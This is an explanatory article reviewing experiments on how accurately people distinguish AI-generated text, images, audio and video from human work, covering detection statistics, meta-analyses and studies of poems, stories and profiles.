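# How well people tell machine-generated content from human work, and how well they think they do

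## What is being tested, and how is success measured?

AI-generated content is text, imagery, sound or video that an AI model has produced. Researchers study whether people can tell it from human work by showing them a mixture of the two and asking where each item came from. They call this judgement detection, and they call the AI model that produced an item its generator. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a similar test, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages and tries to tell a machine from a person. Two common summaries of the results are that people do no better than a coin toss and that people think they do much better than that. Each is true of some experiments and false of others, and much of the disagreement comes from how the experimenters designed the test and which score they reported.

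Generators can now produce most kinds of content people see on screens. Language models write essays, news reports, reviews and chat messages. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's image tools produce 4 billion pictures a week. The same tools edit existing pictures while keeping the people and products in them consistent. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced a video generator whose new feature was matching dialogue and sound effects. The company withdrew the product in April 2026. According to ElevenLabs' product page *Creatify Aurora 2.0*, one photograph and one audio clip are now enough to make a talking video of up to 59 seconds.

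Knowing whether a person or a machine made something doesn't tell you whether it is true or good. A real photograph can carry a false caption, and a language model can summarise a football match correctly. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) separated origin from truth by including both real and fake human-made posts alongside AI-made ones. Participants were more receptive to the human-made posts, even when those posts were fake. Similarly, a reader who calls an essay "AI" because it is dull is judging its quality rather than its origin. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) asked expert annotators which texts they preferred as well as which texts a person had written. Their preferences split about evenly overall, but they strongly favoured the machine's text when they could not clearly identify the source.

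### The experiments

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, used more or less the standard design. Each of 973 American adults watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, nine AI-made and nine human-made, in random order. After each clip, they classified it as AI-generated or human-made and rated their certainty from 0% to 100%. The researchers paired every AI-made clip with a human-made one on the same topic and showed each participant only one of the two, so participants could not use the topic to identify the AI-made clips. On average, participants classified 62.5% of the clips correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, known as the chance level.

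That figure depends on the clips as well as the people. Xue and colleagues chose their final 42 clips from 58 candidates after a pilot test, partly by how difficult each had proved, and harder or easier clips would have changed the average. The even split between AI-made and human-made clips was also a choice. Outside the laboratory, the share of AI-made items (the base rate) is seldom exactly half, which changes how likely an "AI" verdict is to be correct.

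The certainty ratings measure calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches their accuracy. Well-calibrated people are right 70% of the time when they say they are 70% sure. Researchers distinguish between overconfidence about one's total score, one's rank among other people, and single answers.

Some studies allow more than two answers. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* asked participants to rate how likely each post was to be AI-made. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of people working online with human and AI teammates, offered "not sure" as a third answer and left those answers out of the sensitivity scores. Leaving them out is reasonable, but it can inflate the score of a participant who says "not sure" whenever the case is hard.

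A larger change is to show two items side by side. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) gave more than 3,800 people short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, each followed by two answers, one from a person and one from a GPT model. Participants had to pick the AI's answer on some trials and the person's on others. Wang and colleagues used single texts, pairs and two rarer formats. In one, a person wrote exactly one of three texts, so chance accuracy is 33%. In the other, an open pair, either text, both or neither may be human, so chance accuracy is 25% if the four combinations are equally common. A score of 60% therefore means different things depending on the format, and summaries that pool studies do not always adjust for this.

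Live conversation is the format closest to Turing's game. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each participant chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at once, then said which was the person. When the AI system was GPT-4.5 with instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, participants chose it 73% of the time, so they were right in only 27% of those conversations. Participants who couldn't tell the two apart would have been right about 50% of the time, so these participants did perceive a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

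When an AI system has edited human work, it is hard to decide what counts as a correct answer. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) raises the case of a person's text that an AI tool has lightly polished, which neither "human-written" nor "AI-generated" describes well. With photographs, the experimenter can at least define the edit exactly. In *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, Deng (2026) had an image model replace one part of a photograph, for example swapping a dog for a cat or, less plausibly, for a toaster. The 59 participants saw both untouched and edited photographs and judged whether AI had modified each one. They were right on 841 of 1,704 trials with an edited photograph, or 49%.

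That 49% covers only the edited pictures, and someone who answered "modified" every time would have scored 100% on them. Whether people did better than chance also depends on how often they called untouched pictures modified.

### Two error rates and what to do with them

The hit rate is the share of AI-made items that a judge calls AI-made. The false-alarm rate is the share of human-made items that the judge wrongly calls AI-made. Neither rate means much alone, but Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the two together fully describe a judge's performance in a test that presents items one at a time and allows two answers.

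Hit rate alone can be misleading, as a comparison of people and AI models judging portrait photographs shows. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96.2% of the AI-made portraits, compared with 84.7% for the human participants. But the model also called most of the real photographs AI-made, correctly identifying only 31.8% of them as real, compared with 85.7% for people.

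Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, counts both kinds of error, but it mixes how well the judge tells the items apart with which answer the judge leans towards. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s, separates the two. The theory assumes that each item gives the judge some impression of how machine-like it is. AI-made items give a stronger impression on average, but some human work seems more machine-like than some AI-made work. The judge sets a threshold, called the criterion, and answers "AI" whenever the impression exceeds it. Lowering the threshold catches more AI-made items (hits) but also labels more human work as AI (false alarms). The judge can get more hits and fewer false alarms at the same time only if the gap between the two sets of impressions is wider.

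Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the size of that gap, in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the distance of the judge's threshold from the neutral point halfway between the two averages. Both follow from the two rates:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d' of zero means the judge cannot tell the two kinds apart. A negative c means the judge leans towards answering "AI", and a positive c means the judge leans towards "human".

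Take two judges who each see ten AI-made and ten human-made items.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made items called "AI" | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Human-made items called "AI" | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Accuracy | 13 of 20 (65%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| z(hit rate) | 0.524 | 1.282 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −0.253 | 0.253 |
| d' | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| c | −0.14 | −0.77 |

Judges A and B are equally accurate when there are equal numbers of AI and human items. A University of Birmingham teaching handout gives accuracy in that case as 0.5 + (H − F)/2, where H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, and H − F is 0.3 for both judges. B distinguishes the items somewhat better but loses that advantage by strongly favouring the answer "AI". With a neutral threshold, a judge's expected accuracy is Φ(d'/2), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the bell curve back into a proportion.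 That gives about 65% for A, who is already nearly neutral, and about 70% for B. Anyone who would suffer from a false accusation might still prefer to be judged by A, because B accuses six in ten innocent people.

Twenty answers are far too few to rank two real people. Had B called one more human-made item "AI", B's d' would have dropped to about 0.76, just below A's. In a small test, a judge may also have no false alarms or a perfect hit rate, which makes z infinite. The usual correction adds half an item to the count of hits and to the count of false alarms, and one item to each total. Xue and colleagues used it for their 18 clips. It would shrink the estimates here slightly, to 0.70 for A and 0.87 for B.

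The formulas, applied to the overall rates in the portrait study, give the human participants a d' of about 2.1 with almost no bias, and Claude Opus 4.8 a d' of about 1.3 with a c of about −1.1. Although Claude had the higher hit rate, it was clearly the worse judge. The participants in the video study had an average d' of 0.66 and a c of 0.02, so their 62.5% reflects weak sensitivity rather than a general leaning either way.

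The same two numbers, d' and c, help in judging whether training works, because even a course that only makes people more suspicious will raise their hit rate. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that d' was 0.36 higher after training, with no significant shift in c.

d' is free of bias only if both sets of impressions follow a bell curve and the two curves are equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal width the more doubtful assumption and note that two-answer data cannot test it. If the widths differ, d' changes with the judge's threshold, so a modest gap like the one between A and B could be partly an artefact. If judges give graded ratings instead, the researcher can count only the surest "AI" ratings as "AI", then include the fairly sure ones, and so on down the scale. This gives a series of paired hit and false-alarm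 rates for the same judge. When these pairs are plotted as points, the area under the curve through them measures sensitivity without assuming equal widths.

Sensitivity also depends on both the judge and the items, so a low d' does not mean that the items are alike. Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on features such as length, typing errors and punctuation, and it separated people's answers from GPT-5's with 92.5% accuracy. Human judges of the same material did far worse, so most of them were not using the distinguishing information in the text.

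### Why pairs are easier

Showing a human item and a machine-generated one side by side helps a judge in two ways. First, the judge picks whichever item seems more machine-like, so doesn't have to decide how machine-like an item must seem before calling it machine-generated. Second, the judge has two pieces of evidence instead of one. Even if the human text reads a little like a machine's, the judge will still choose correctly if the other text reads much more like one.

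The standard model gives the size of the second advantage. On single items, a judge with a neutral threshold has a margin of d'/2 between the threshold and either average, so the expected accuracy is Φ(d'/2). On a pair, the judge compares two impressions whose average difference is d'. Each impression has a standard deviation of 1, so the difference between two independent ones has a standard deviation of √2, and the judge is right with probability Φ(d'/√2). A judge with a d' of 2 would therefore be right about 84% of the time on single items and 92% on pairs, and a judge with a d' of 1 about 69% and 76%. The judge is no more perceptive when judging pairs. A biased judge gains even more from the switch to pairs, because bias lowers accuracy on single items.

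Evidence from actual AI content also favours pairs, but less clearly. Wang and colleagues found gaps of more than 20 percentage points in favour of pairs for Arabic, and a gap of 20 for Russian, but the subject matter changed along with the format (the Russian single texts were academic summaries and the pairs were news), so the format may not explain the whole gap. The exact √2 is also in some doubt. Langley (2006), in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition*, notes that the prediction holds well when people try to detect a faint signal but sometimes fails when they have to tell two kinds of thing apart, which is the task here.

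When people judge items in pairs, the order of the items and the wording of the question can affect the results. A judge can favour whichever item comes first. GPT-4 did so strongly when Zhao and colleagues used it as a judge, although people judging the same pairs did not. The wording matters even though, if exactly one of two answers came from a machine, identifying the AI also identifies the human. In pairs that included an answer from GPT-5, people's d' was 0.77 when they looked for the AI and 0.27 when they looked for the human.

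## How often are people right, and do the experiments match everyday life?

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) is the largest attempt to average the experiments. It is a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones) of 56 papers with 86,155 participants in total. The papers tested how well people detect deepfakes, which are AI-generated media designed to look real, often to deceive. The average accuracy was 55.5%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true averages that fit the data) of 48.9% to 62.1%.

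| Medium | Average accuracy | 95% interval | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% | 15 |
| All | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% | 67 |

These figures are consistent with guessing but don't prove it. The preprint of the paper, titled *As good as chance*, suggested that people guess by describing performance as "consistently at chance level". The published version makes a weaker claim, which is the correct one, that accuracy was not significantly above chance because the intervals include 50%. The overall interval fits a true average of 61% as well as it fits 50%, and the audio interval is too wide to rule out much.

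Nearly all of the interval's 13-point width comes from disagreement between the studies. With tens of thousands of participants, the error from sampling people is well under one percentage point, so adding more would not have narrowed the interval much. The verdict is fragile. In a newer meta-analysis, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) pooled 51 experiments on still pictures of faces, with 13,197 participants, and concluded that people perform above chance. Their average was 56.1%, about half a point higher than the one that Diel and colleagues could not distinguish from chance.

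Diel and colleagues also report a much lower detection rate of 39%, which they derive from an average odds ratio of 0.64. Odds are the number of right answers per wrong answer, so someone guessing between two equally common answers has odds of 1. Odds of 0.64 mean 64 right answers for every 100 wrong ones, or 39% of all answers (64 out of 164). The same conversion turns the interval around the ratio, 0.52 to 0.79, into 34% to 44%, entirely below chance.

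However, an odds ratio divides one set of odds by another, and the conversion works only if the second set is the even odds of guessing. If the second set is instead the odds of recognising a real item, a ratio of 0.64 would also fit people who are right about 55% of the fakes and 66% of the real items, which is better than guessing on both. Even if 39% is the correct hit rate, average accuracy could still be 55.5%, because people who lean towards answering "human" miss many fakes but recognise most real items. Diel and colleagues also label their accuracy figures "sensitivity", which in medical statistics means the hit rate, so the 55.5% may not give real and fake items equal weight.

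### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Diel and colleagues last searched the literature in October 2024, so their average comes from tests of generators that companies have since replaced. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies of text, images and voices published in 2025 and early 2026. Even these studies lag behind the technology because they take time to run and publish. Jain's test of surgeons reading manuscripts, for example, appeared in March 2026 but used ChatGPT-4.

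Ramos thought the studies were too different to average, so listed 34 accuracy estimates with an interval for each. Eight estimates were clearly above 50%, one was clearly below, and the other 25 had intervals that included 50%. The eight were all three estimates for voice, three of the seven for images, and two of the 24 for text. Ramos concludes that people in general do not reliably beat chance.

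That conclusion is stronger than the review can support. Ramos is its only author and searched one database, Scopus, which returned 22,541 records. Ramos read titles and abstracts in Scopus's order of relevance and stopped at 1,200 because the last 100 had contained no eligible study. Eligible studies may well remain among the about 21,000 unread records, and Scopus may not index some computer science venues and preprints, where much of this research appears first.

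The way Ramos calculated the intervals is a bigger problem. Ramos used the number of raters as the sample size, regardless of how many items each rater judged. Twelve of the 30 studies had 21 raters or fewer. Calculated this way, a panel of 20 must average more than 72% to count as clearly above chance, and a panel of two can never meet that standard. Goodman and colleagues (2025) had two raters look for AI-written personal statements among applications to a physical therapy programme. The raters were 97% and 99% accurate, but their interval runs from about 33% to 100%, so the study is among the 25 undecided ones.

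Ramos's method also affects the results of larger studies. In *Judging AI-generated paintings*, 356 people each tried to pick the AI-made painting in six pairs. They were right 54.9% of the time, with an interval of 52.5% to 57.3%, which is a small but clear advantage over guessing. Ramos's method would widen that interval to between 49.7% and 60.0%, so the advantage would no longer be clear. The method can also hide worse-than-chance performance. *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* (Langer, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that 37 children aged six to ten did significantly worse than chance overall, and worst on faces, at 43%. Under Ramos's method their result isn't clearly below 50%, because 37 raters give an interval of about 15 points on either side.

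So people probably beat chance in more than eight of the studies. But people can beat chance and still often be wrong. One of the eight studies, on cloned voices, is titled *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025).

Ramos's review leaves out video, where recent results are similar to the 62.5% that Xue and colleagues reported. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) mixed 18 real clips with 18 from Google's Veo 3 and two other generators. Participants were right 60% of the time, but accuracy varied widely with the generation method and what the clip showed.

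### Two large surveys

Two surveys used large samples, and in both, people were right very close to 50% of the time. For *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023), Frank, Herbert and colleagues tested 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China in the summer of 2022 and analyzed data from 2,609 of them. Each participant judged recorded speech, portraits or news articles, half of them generated, on a scale from "definitely non-human" to "definitely human". German participants had both the lowest average accuracy, 45.9% for portraits, and the highest, 59.2% for speech. Every other average fell between 48% and 55%. The researchers suspect that the German synthetic voice was worse, since it sounded more robotic to them than the others.

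Most participants leaned strongly towards answering "human". Americans called 74% of the real recordings human and 72% of the generated ones. That gives a hit rate of 28% and a false-alarm rate of 26%, for a d' of about 0.04, so they could barely tell the two apart. With portraits, Americans called more of the generated faces human (78%) than the real ones (74%), and the gap was wider among Germans, at 79% against 71%.

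American and Chinese participants were about equally accurate on speech, but the Chinese participants were less likely to answer "human", so they caught more of the generated recordings and mistook more of the real ones for generated.

Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *As Good as a Coin Toss*, tested 1,276 North Americans on images, audio, silent video and video with sound, and collected more than 124,000 judgements. Overall accuracy was 51.2%, ranging from 49.4% for images to 54.5% for video with sound. Participants correctly identified 64.6% of the authentic items but only 38.8% of those with synthetic content. A hit rate of 38.8% and a false-alarm rate of 35.4% give a d' of about 0.09 and a c of about 0.33, which again means that participants could barely tell the two apart and clearly leaned towards answering "human".

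Participants in Cooke and colleagues' study may have done better on video with sound than a comparison with 50% suggests. For those clips, they chose among four answers: all authentic, only the sound synthetic, only the picture synthetic, or both synthetic. If only the exact answer counted as correct, guessing would score 25% on average, and the participants' 54.5% would be well above chance.

### What the experiments leave out

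Cooke and colleagues designed their survey to feel like a social media feed. Participants were told to scroll through one item after another at their usual browsing pace. They got no feedback and did not know what share of the items was synthetic. All the synthetic items came from tools that anyone could use. Earlier studies of audio and video had mostly reported higher accuracy, and the researchers suggest that feed-like conditions make people worse at the task. That is plausible but untested, because they did not show the same items to a second group under ordinary laboratory conditions.

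Even in this survey, participants read an explanation of synthetic media first and had to judge every item. Few people approach their messages that way, and a warning may make a large difference. In a study by Kober, Streit and Wood (2026), included in Ramos's review, women talked with virtual avatars controlled by either an AI system or a human experimenter. Those who knew in advance that they might be talking to an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those without the warning. The study had only 21 participants, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The result without a warning agrees with a much bigger experiment, *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, in which 786 people worked in group chats without knowing that some of their teammates were AI agents. When the researchers asked them afterwards who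 had been human, they did no better than chance.

In everyday life, people may never ask whether a machine wrote what they are reading. Zhu and Molnar showed more than 1,300 Americans AI-generated messages, such as an apology sent by email, and told some of the readers nothing about who or what had written them. Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* that these readers assumed a person had written the messages, and they formed good impressions of the sender. Readers who knew that the messages were AI-generated judged the sender harshly. Molnar describes the no-information group as the one closest to ordinary life in *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI*.

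To catch an AI-written message in everyday life, a reader must first wonder about its source and then judge it correctly. A laboratory hit rate therefore covers only the second step. If people wondered about one AI-written message in ten and recognised 60% of those, they would catch 6% of the AI-written messages they received. The one in ten is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure for most kinds of content. It probably differs a good deal between a birthday greeting and a student essay, for example.

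The even mix of real and generated items also makes the experiments less representative of everyday life. Participants in both large surveys did not know that about half the items were synthetic, and leaning towards "human" is reasonable for people who expect most of what they see to come from other people. This lean lowers their accuracy only when generated items are common. If the participants in Cooke and colleagues' survey kept the same accuracy rates for real and for synthetic items, they would be right 63% of the time in a feed where 5% of the items are synthetic, and 41% of the time in one where 90% are.

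In practice people would presumably adjust as they came to expect more AI content, and in some markets they already have reason to. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites an estimate that more than half of the new books released in 2025 contain AI-generated text, although such estimates depend on automatic detectors of uneven quality.

Hand-picking the items can raise or lower the measured accuracy. The generated portraits that Frank and colleagues used came from an existing collection. Its makers had checked the portraits for uniform backgrounds and obvious flaws, then matched each one to a similar real photograph. A careful forger would do some of the same work, but someone who posts hundreds of generated pictures a day would not, so those pictures are presumably easier to spot.

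Context is even harder to reproduce in an experiment. The journal version of *As Good as a Coin Toss* notes that its survey left out captions, other people's comments and counts of likes, and that participants could not check where an item came from. Outside an experiment, a suspicious person can look at the rest of an account, search for the original photograph or telephone the supposed sender. These checks don't make anyone better at seeing or hearing the difference, but they can settle the question when looking and listening can't. However, they help only people who are already suspicious, and a convincing caption or a trusted sender could make people less likely to suspect a fake.

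### Suspicion in book reviews

Amazon customer reviews include suspicions of AI writing that no experimenter prompted. Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of bestsellers in eight categories and used a language model to find those alleging that AI had written the book. A human check of 50 reviews matched the model's labels on 49. The model flagged 38 reviews (4.4%), but a closer reading showed that two of them made no such accusation.

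Accusations were most common for books about generative AI, where 13 of the 37 critical reviews (35.1%) made one, all about the same three titles. The rate did not exceed 6% in any other category. This pattern may partly reflect real differences in AI use, since self-published books drew more suspicion than those from established publishers and may also contain more AI text. It may also partly reflect the subject, because someone who has just read a bad book about ChatGPT can easily suspect that ChatGPT wrote it.

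Dibia couldn't verify who had written most of the books, so we can't tell from the reviews how often the accusations were right. Two were certainly wrong, because the books came out before ChatGPT existed. One reviewer in 2024 accused a book from 2018, and another in 2025 thought that a book from 2019 read as if its author had copied it from ChatGPT. These reviewers were using "AI" as a word for bad writing, and others may have been too. Of the 36 real accusations, seven came with no evidence, and 11 rested mainly on shallow content or poor writing, which human authors also produce.

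Seven other reviewers had better reasons, relying mainly on visible AI output, such as generated pictures, or on doubts that the author existed. Experiments that use isolated passages of text remove this kind of evidence. Dibia's sample can't show how common suspicion is among readers generally, because it consists of critical reviews that other customers had voted helpful. It largely leaves out readers who suspected nothing, or who suspected AI and didn't mind.

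### What a single average hides

An average of 50% can arise when everyone guesses, or when half the people are always right and the other half always wrong. Real panels sometimes include people who are almost always wrong. In *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, three raters compared treatment plans from GPT-5 with plans from experts, in 18 pairs, and tried to pick the AI's. One was right 10 times, one six times and one only once. The third rater evidently saw a difference but misread it, like the people in Jones and Bergen's test who took GPT-4.5 for the human. Telling that rater which kind of plan was the AI's would probably help a great deal, but it wouldn't help someone who saw no difference.

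Accuracy depends as much on the material as on the people judging it. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, readers correctly identified the source of 83.1% of 320 answers, including 96% of the human ones and 70% of the AI ones. For images, *What you see is not what you get anymore* (Högemann, Betke and Thomas, 2025) cites averages from 48% for untrained people judging faces to about 75% in a test with more than 50,000 participants. The study's own participants recognised 63.7% of the AI-generated images, according to Ramos, but only 29% of those from one generator, FLUX.1-dev. Readers also differ widely, and some who use language models every day do far better than any of these averages.

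Even a precise average may depend on a handful of items. The 54.9% for paintings has an interval less than five points wide, but that interval reflects only how much the average would vary if other people judged the same six pairs. The share of participants who picked the AI-made painting ranged from 32.6% on the hardest pair to 86.2% on the easiest. With six different pairs, the same 356 people could have scored well above 60% or below 50%.

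## Can ordinary readers recognise text written by a language model?

Readers with no special experience of language models could recognise text from OpenAI's GPT-2 a little better than chance, but not text from its larger successor, GPT-3. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to judge five passages each. The passages were local news articles, recipes or stories that began "Once upon a time", each cut off soon after its hundredth word. Readers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine's passages came from GPT-2, and 49.9% when they came from GPT-3.

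Readers in the GPT-3 group answered "human" about two thirds of the time. They called roughly 36% of GPT-3's passages machine-made and, judging by their other scores, about 35% of the passages by people, so they had practically no ability to tell the two apart. Accuracy fell furthest for stories, from 62% to 48%. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* describes the same change across a larger literature, in which readers could detect the output of early models but often do no better than chance with newer ones.

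Clark and colleagues also read 150 of the explanations readers gave for their answers about GPT-3's passages. Nearly half of the reasons were about form, such as spelling, grammar and tone, and only a quarter were about what the passage said. Readers often drew opposite conclusions from the same feature, and could take a spelling mistake as proof of either a person or a machine. One reader wrote that AI usually has "terrible grammer", a belief that was already out of date in 2021.

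Short training helped a little. The researchers tested three kinds on 1,170 new readers: written advice on what to look for, three practice passages with the answers explained, and three practice pairs. Only the practice passages improved accuracy significantly, raising it to 55%, and the improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. Most of the gain came from stories, perhaps because the examples corrected a belief that machines cannot write creatively.

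### Which cues readers use and which ones work

Readers who are right half the time may be guessing, or they may be relying on cues that mislead them as often as they help. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) distinguished between these possibilities in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*. Their six experiments had 4,600 participants and used 7,600 self-presentations, short self-descriptions of the kind people post on professional, dating and home-rental sites. Some came from real profiles and the rest from language models of GPT-3's generation, which the researchers had customised for the task.

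In the three main experiments, accuracy was between about 50% and 52%. Participants who judged home-rental hosts were right 52.2% of the time. Those who judged dating profiles and could earn money for correct answers were right 51.6% of the time. Those who judged professional profiles and learned after each answer whether they had been right scored 51.2%. So neither laziness nor a lack of feedback explains the poor results.

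The participants agreed with one another slightly more than they would have by guessing. Jakesch and colleagues measured a Fleiss' kappa of 0.07, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The participants' accuracy was so close to 50% that they can't have agreed because they knew the answers, so they must have shared some mistaken ideas about what AI writing looks like.

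When the researchers asked participants to explain an answer, 40% of the explanations mentioned content, 28% grammar and 24% tone. Participants associated family stories and warm, genuine-sounding language with a person, and a monotonous style with a machine. But people are often wrong about why they made a judgement, so the researchers also inferred the cues from participants' answers. Software measured features such as word length, pronouns and topics, and a separate group of 1,300 online workers marked profiles that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. The researchers then used the same features in two statistical models, one to predict whether participants would answer "AI" and the other whether AI had written the profile.

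| Feature of the profile | How participants answered | Where such profiles came from |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | "AI" more often (odds up 10.5%) | AI more often (odds up 23%) |
| Repetition | "AI" more often (odds up 8%) | AI more often (odds up 47%) |
| Grammatical errors | "AI" more often (odds up 5%) | AI less often (odds down 15%) |
| Long words, unusual word pairs | "AI" more often | Mostly people |
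| First-person pronouns, family topics | "Human" more often | No clear link |
| Greater length, a focus on the past | "Human" more often | No clear link |

Participants noticed the two useful cues but gave them too little weight, particularly repetition. They lost the accuracy they had gained from these cues by mistaking human-written profiles for machine-generated ones when they saw grammatical errors or long words. Informal wording also misled them, because they took contractions as a sign of a human author.

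A simple rule classified a profile as AI-made if at least a third of the online workers who read it had marked it as nonsensical or repetitive. The rule was right 58.8% of the time, and Jakesch and colleagues conclude that participants could have done equally well by using only those two cues. That is probably too optimistic for a single reader, since the rule combined the observations of two or three people. A model using all the features predicted participants' answers correctly only 57.6% of the time, so mistaken cues can't explain everything, and much of the variation must have come from guessing or individual habits.

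Even so, the researchers could use these weak shared cues to pick out generated profiles that seemed more human than real ones. They trained classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) on the participants' answers to estimate how human a profile would seem, then used those estimates to select from newly generated profiles. In three further experiments, participants called 65.7% of the selected profiles human, compared with 51.6% of ordinary generated profiles and 51.7% of human-written profiles. For selected professional profiles, the figure reached 71%. In an even mix of selected and human-written profiles, readers who answered at the overall rates would be right only 43% of the time, with a d' of about −0.36.

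These particular cues are probably out of date. Newer models presumably write less nonsense and repeat themselves less in a short profile, which would leave readers with mostly misleading cues. *Text editions*, Lancaster University's description of a dataset of such judgements, warns that polish, repetition, punctuation and formulaic structure may seem revealing, but people's writing can contain all of them. A user can also tell a model to avoid them.

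### Why poems and stories can push readers below chance

Readers did worse than chance at telling AI-generated poems from human ones in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). Porter and Machery collected five poems by each of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 for poems in the style of each poet and used the first five it produced, without selecting among them. Each of 1,634 participants judged the ten poems for one poet, five real and five imitations. They were right 46.6% of the time and called the imitations human more often than they did the originals. The five poems that participants least often called human were all by real poets.

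Porter and Machery attribute this to readers' tastes and expectations. People who rarely read poetry prefer poems with a plain meaning and a regular rhythm, and ChatGPT's poems had both. They also expect a machine to write bad poems. So they conclude that a person wrote the poems they enjoy, and when a poem by T. S. Eliot puzzles them, they suspect it is machine-generated gibberish.

A second experiment supports both halves of this explanation. The researchers told some of 696 new participants that all the poems were written by humans, told others that all were AI-generated, and told the rest nothing. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the AI poems about one point higher for overall quality than the human poems. Those told that the poems were AI-generated rated them about 0.8 points lower than those told that they were human.

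About 90% of the people in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year or less, and two thirds were not familiar at all with the poet whose work they judged. The result therefore provides little evidence about regular readers of poetry. The model was also old, and 89% of its poems rhymed in every line, compared with 40% of those by human poets. Participants may have taken rhyme as a sign of a human author, although the evidence for that did not meet the study's own threshold.

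Newer experiments with short stories found much the same pattern. In *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026), Sears and Weisberg first had 1,682 adults each read and rate one of six stories. Three were by people and three by ChatGPT, on similar themes. The researchers told each participant that a person or an AI had written the story, sometimes falsely, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports in *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings*.

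Participants rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than the human-written ones, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026). Being told the author was human raised ratings by another 3%, so the highest ratings went to ChatGPT's stories with a false human label. Three stories of each kind are too few to rank ChatGPT against human authors in general, since one weak human story could account for much of the difference. The label effect is more reliable, because the researchers could attach both labels to the same story.

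Other experiments show that readers mark down work they believe is AI-made. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. The first five varied the point of view, the emotional tone and whether the characters were people, animals or robots, and readers still gave lower ratings to work with an AI label. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which the label lowered ratings even when a person had written the story.

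Sears and Weisberg then asked 905 other people to read two stories on the same theme, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and say which was the person's. Participants were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. Sears and Weisberg describe these results in the abstract as "no better than chance", but 39% is worse than chance. If about half of the 905 took part in each experiment, guessing would nearly always give a result within five points of 50%. Like the people who took GPT-4.5 for the human, readers in the first experiment must have noticed a real difference but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The gap between the two experiments is also too large to be due to chance, so the choice of stories or the procedure probably matters a good deal.

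Weisberg's explanation resembles Porter and Machery's. In The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), she suggests that people underestimate AI because they assume creative writing requires emotional understanding and lived experience. Cameron Jones, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, told reporters that language models learn to be an average, inoffensive character who appeals to almost everyone. If both are right, readers could sometimes find the human story by choosing the one they like less, but this is a poor general rule because it fails whenever the human story is better. Participants who said they knew more about AI did better, while those who said they knew more about fiction did not.

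Readers of unlabelled text may not even consider that an AI could have written it, as Zhu and Molnar found with everyday messages. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, participants compared moral judgements by people and by an AI, then were asked who they thought had written them. Seven participants (2.5%) suggested a non-human author, and more than half thought undergraduates had written everything.

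### How genre and length affect accuracy

Most of these results come from models that companies have long since replaced. In Zhao and colleagues' more recent comparison with GPT-5, people had a weak but real ability to tell the difference. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *TURING*, collecting 9,164 judgements from 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres, half written by people and half by language models. Of the 7,943 judgements left after they removed low-quality answers, about 59% were correct, somewhat above chance. Participants leaned slightly towards answering "human".

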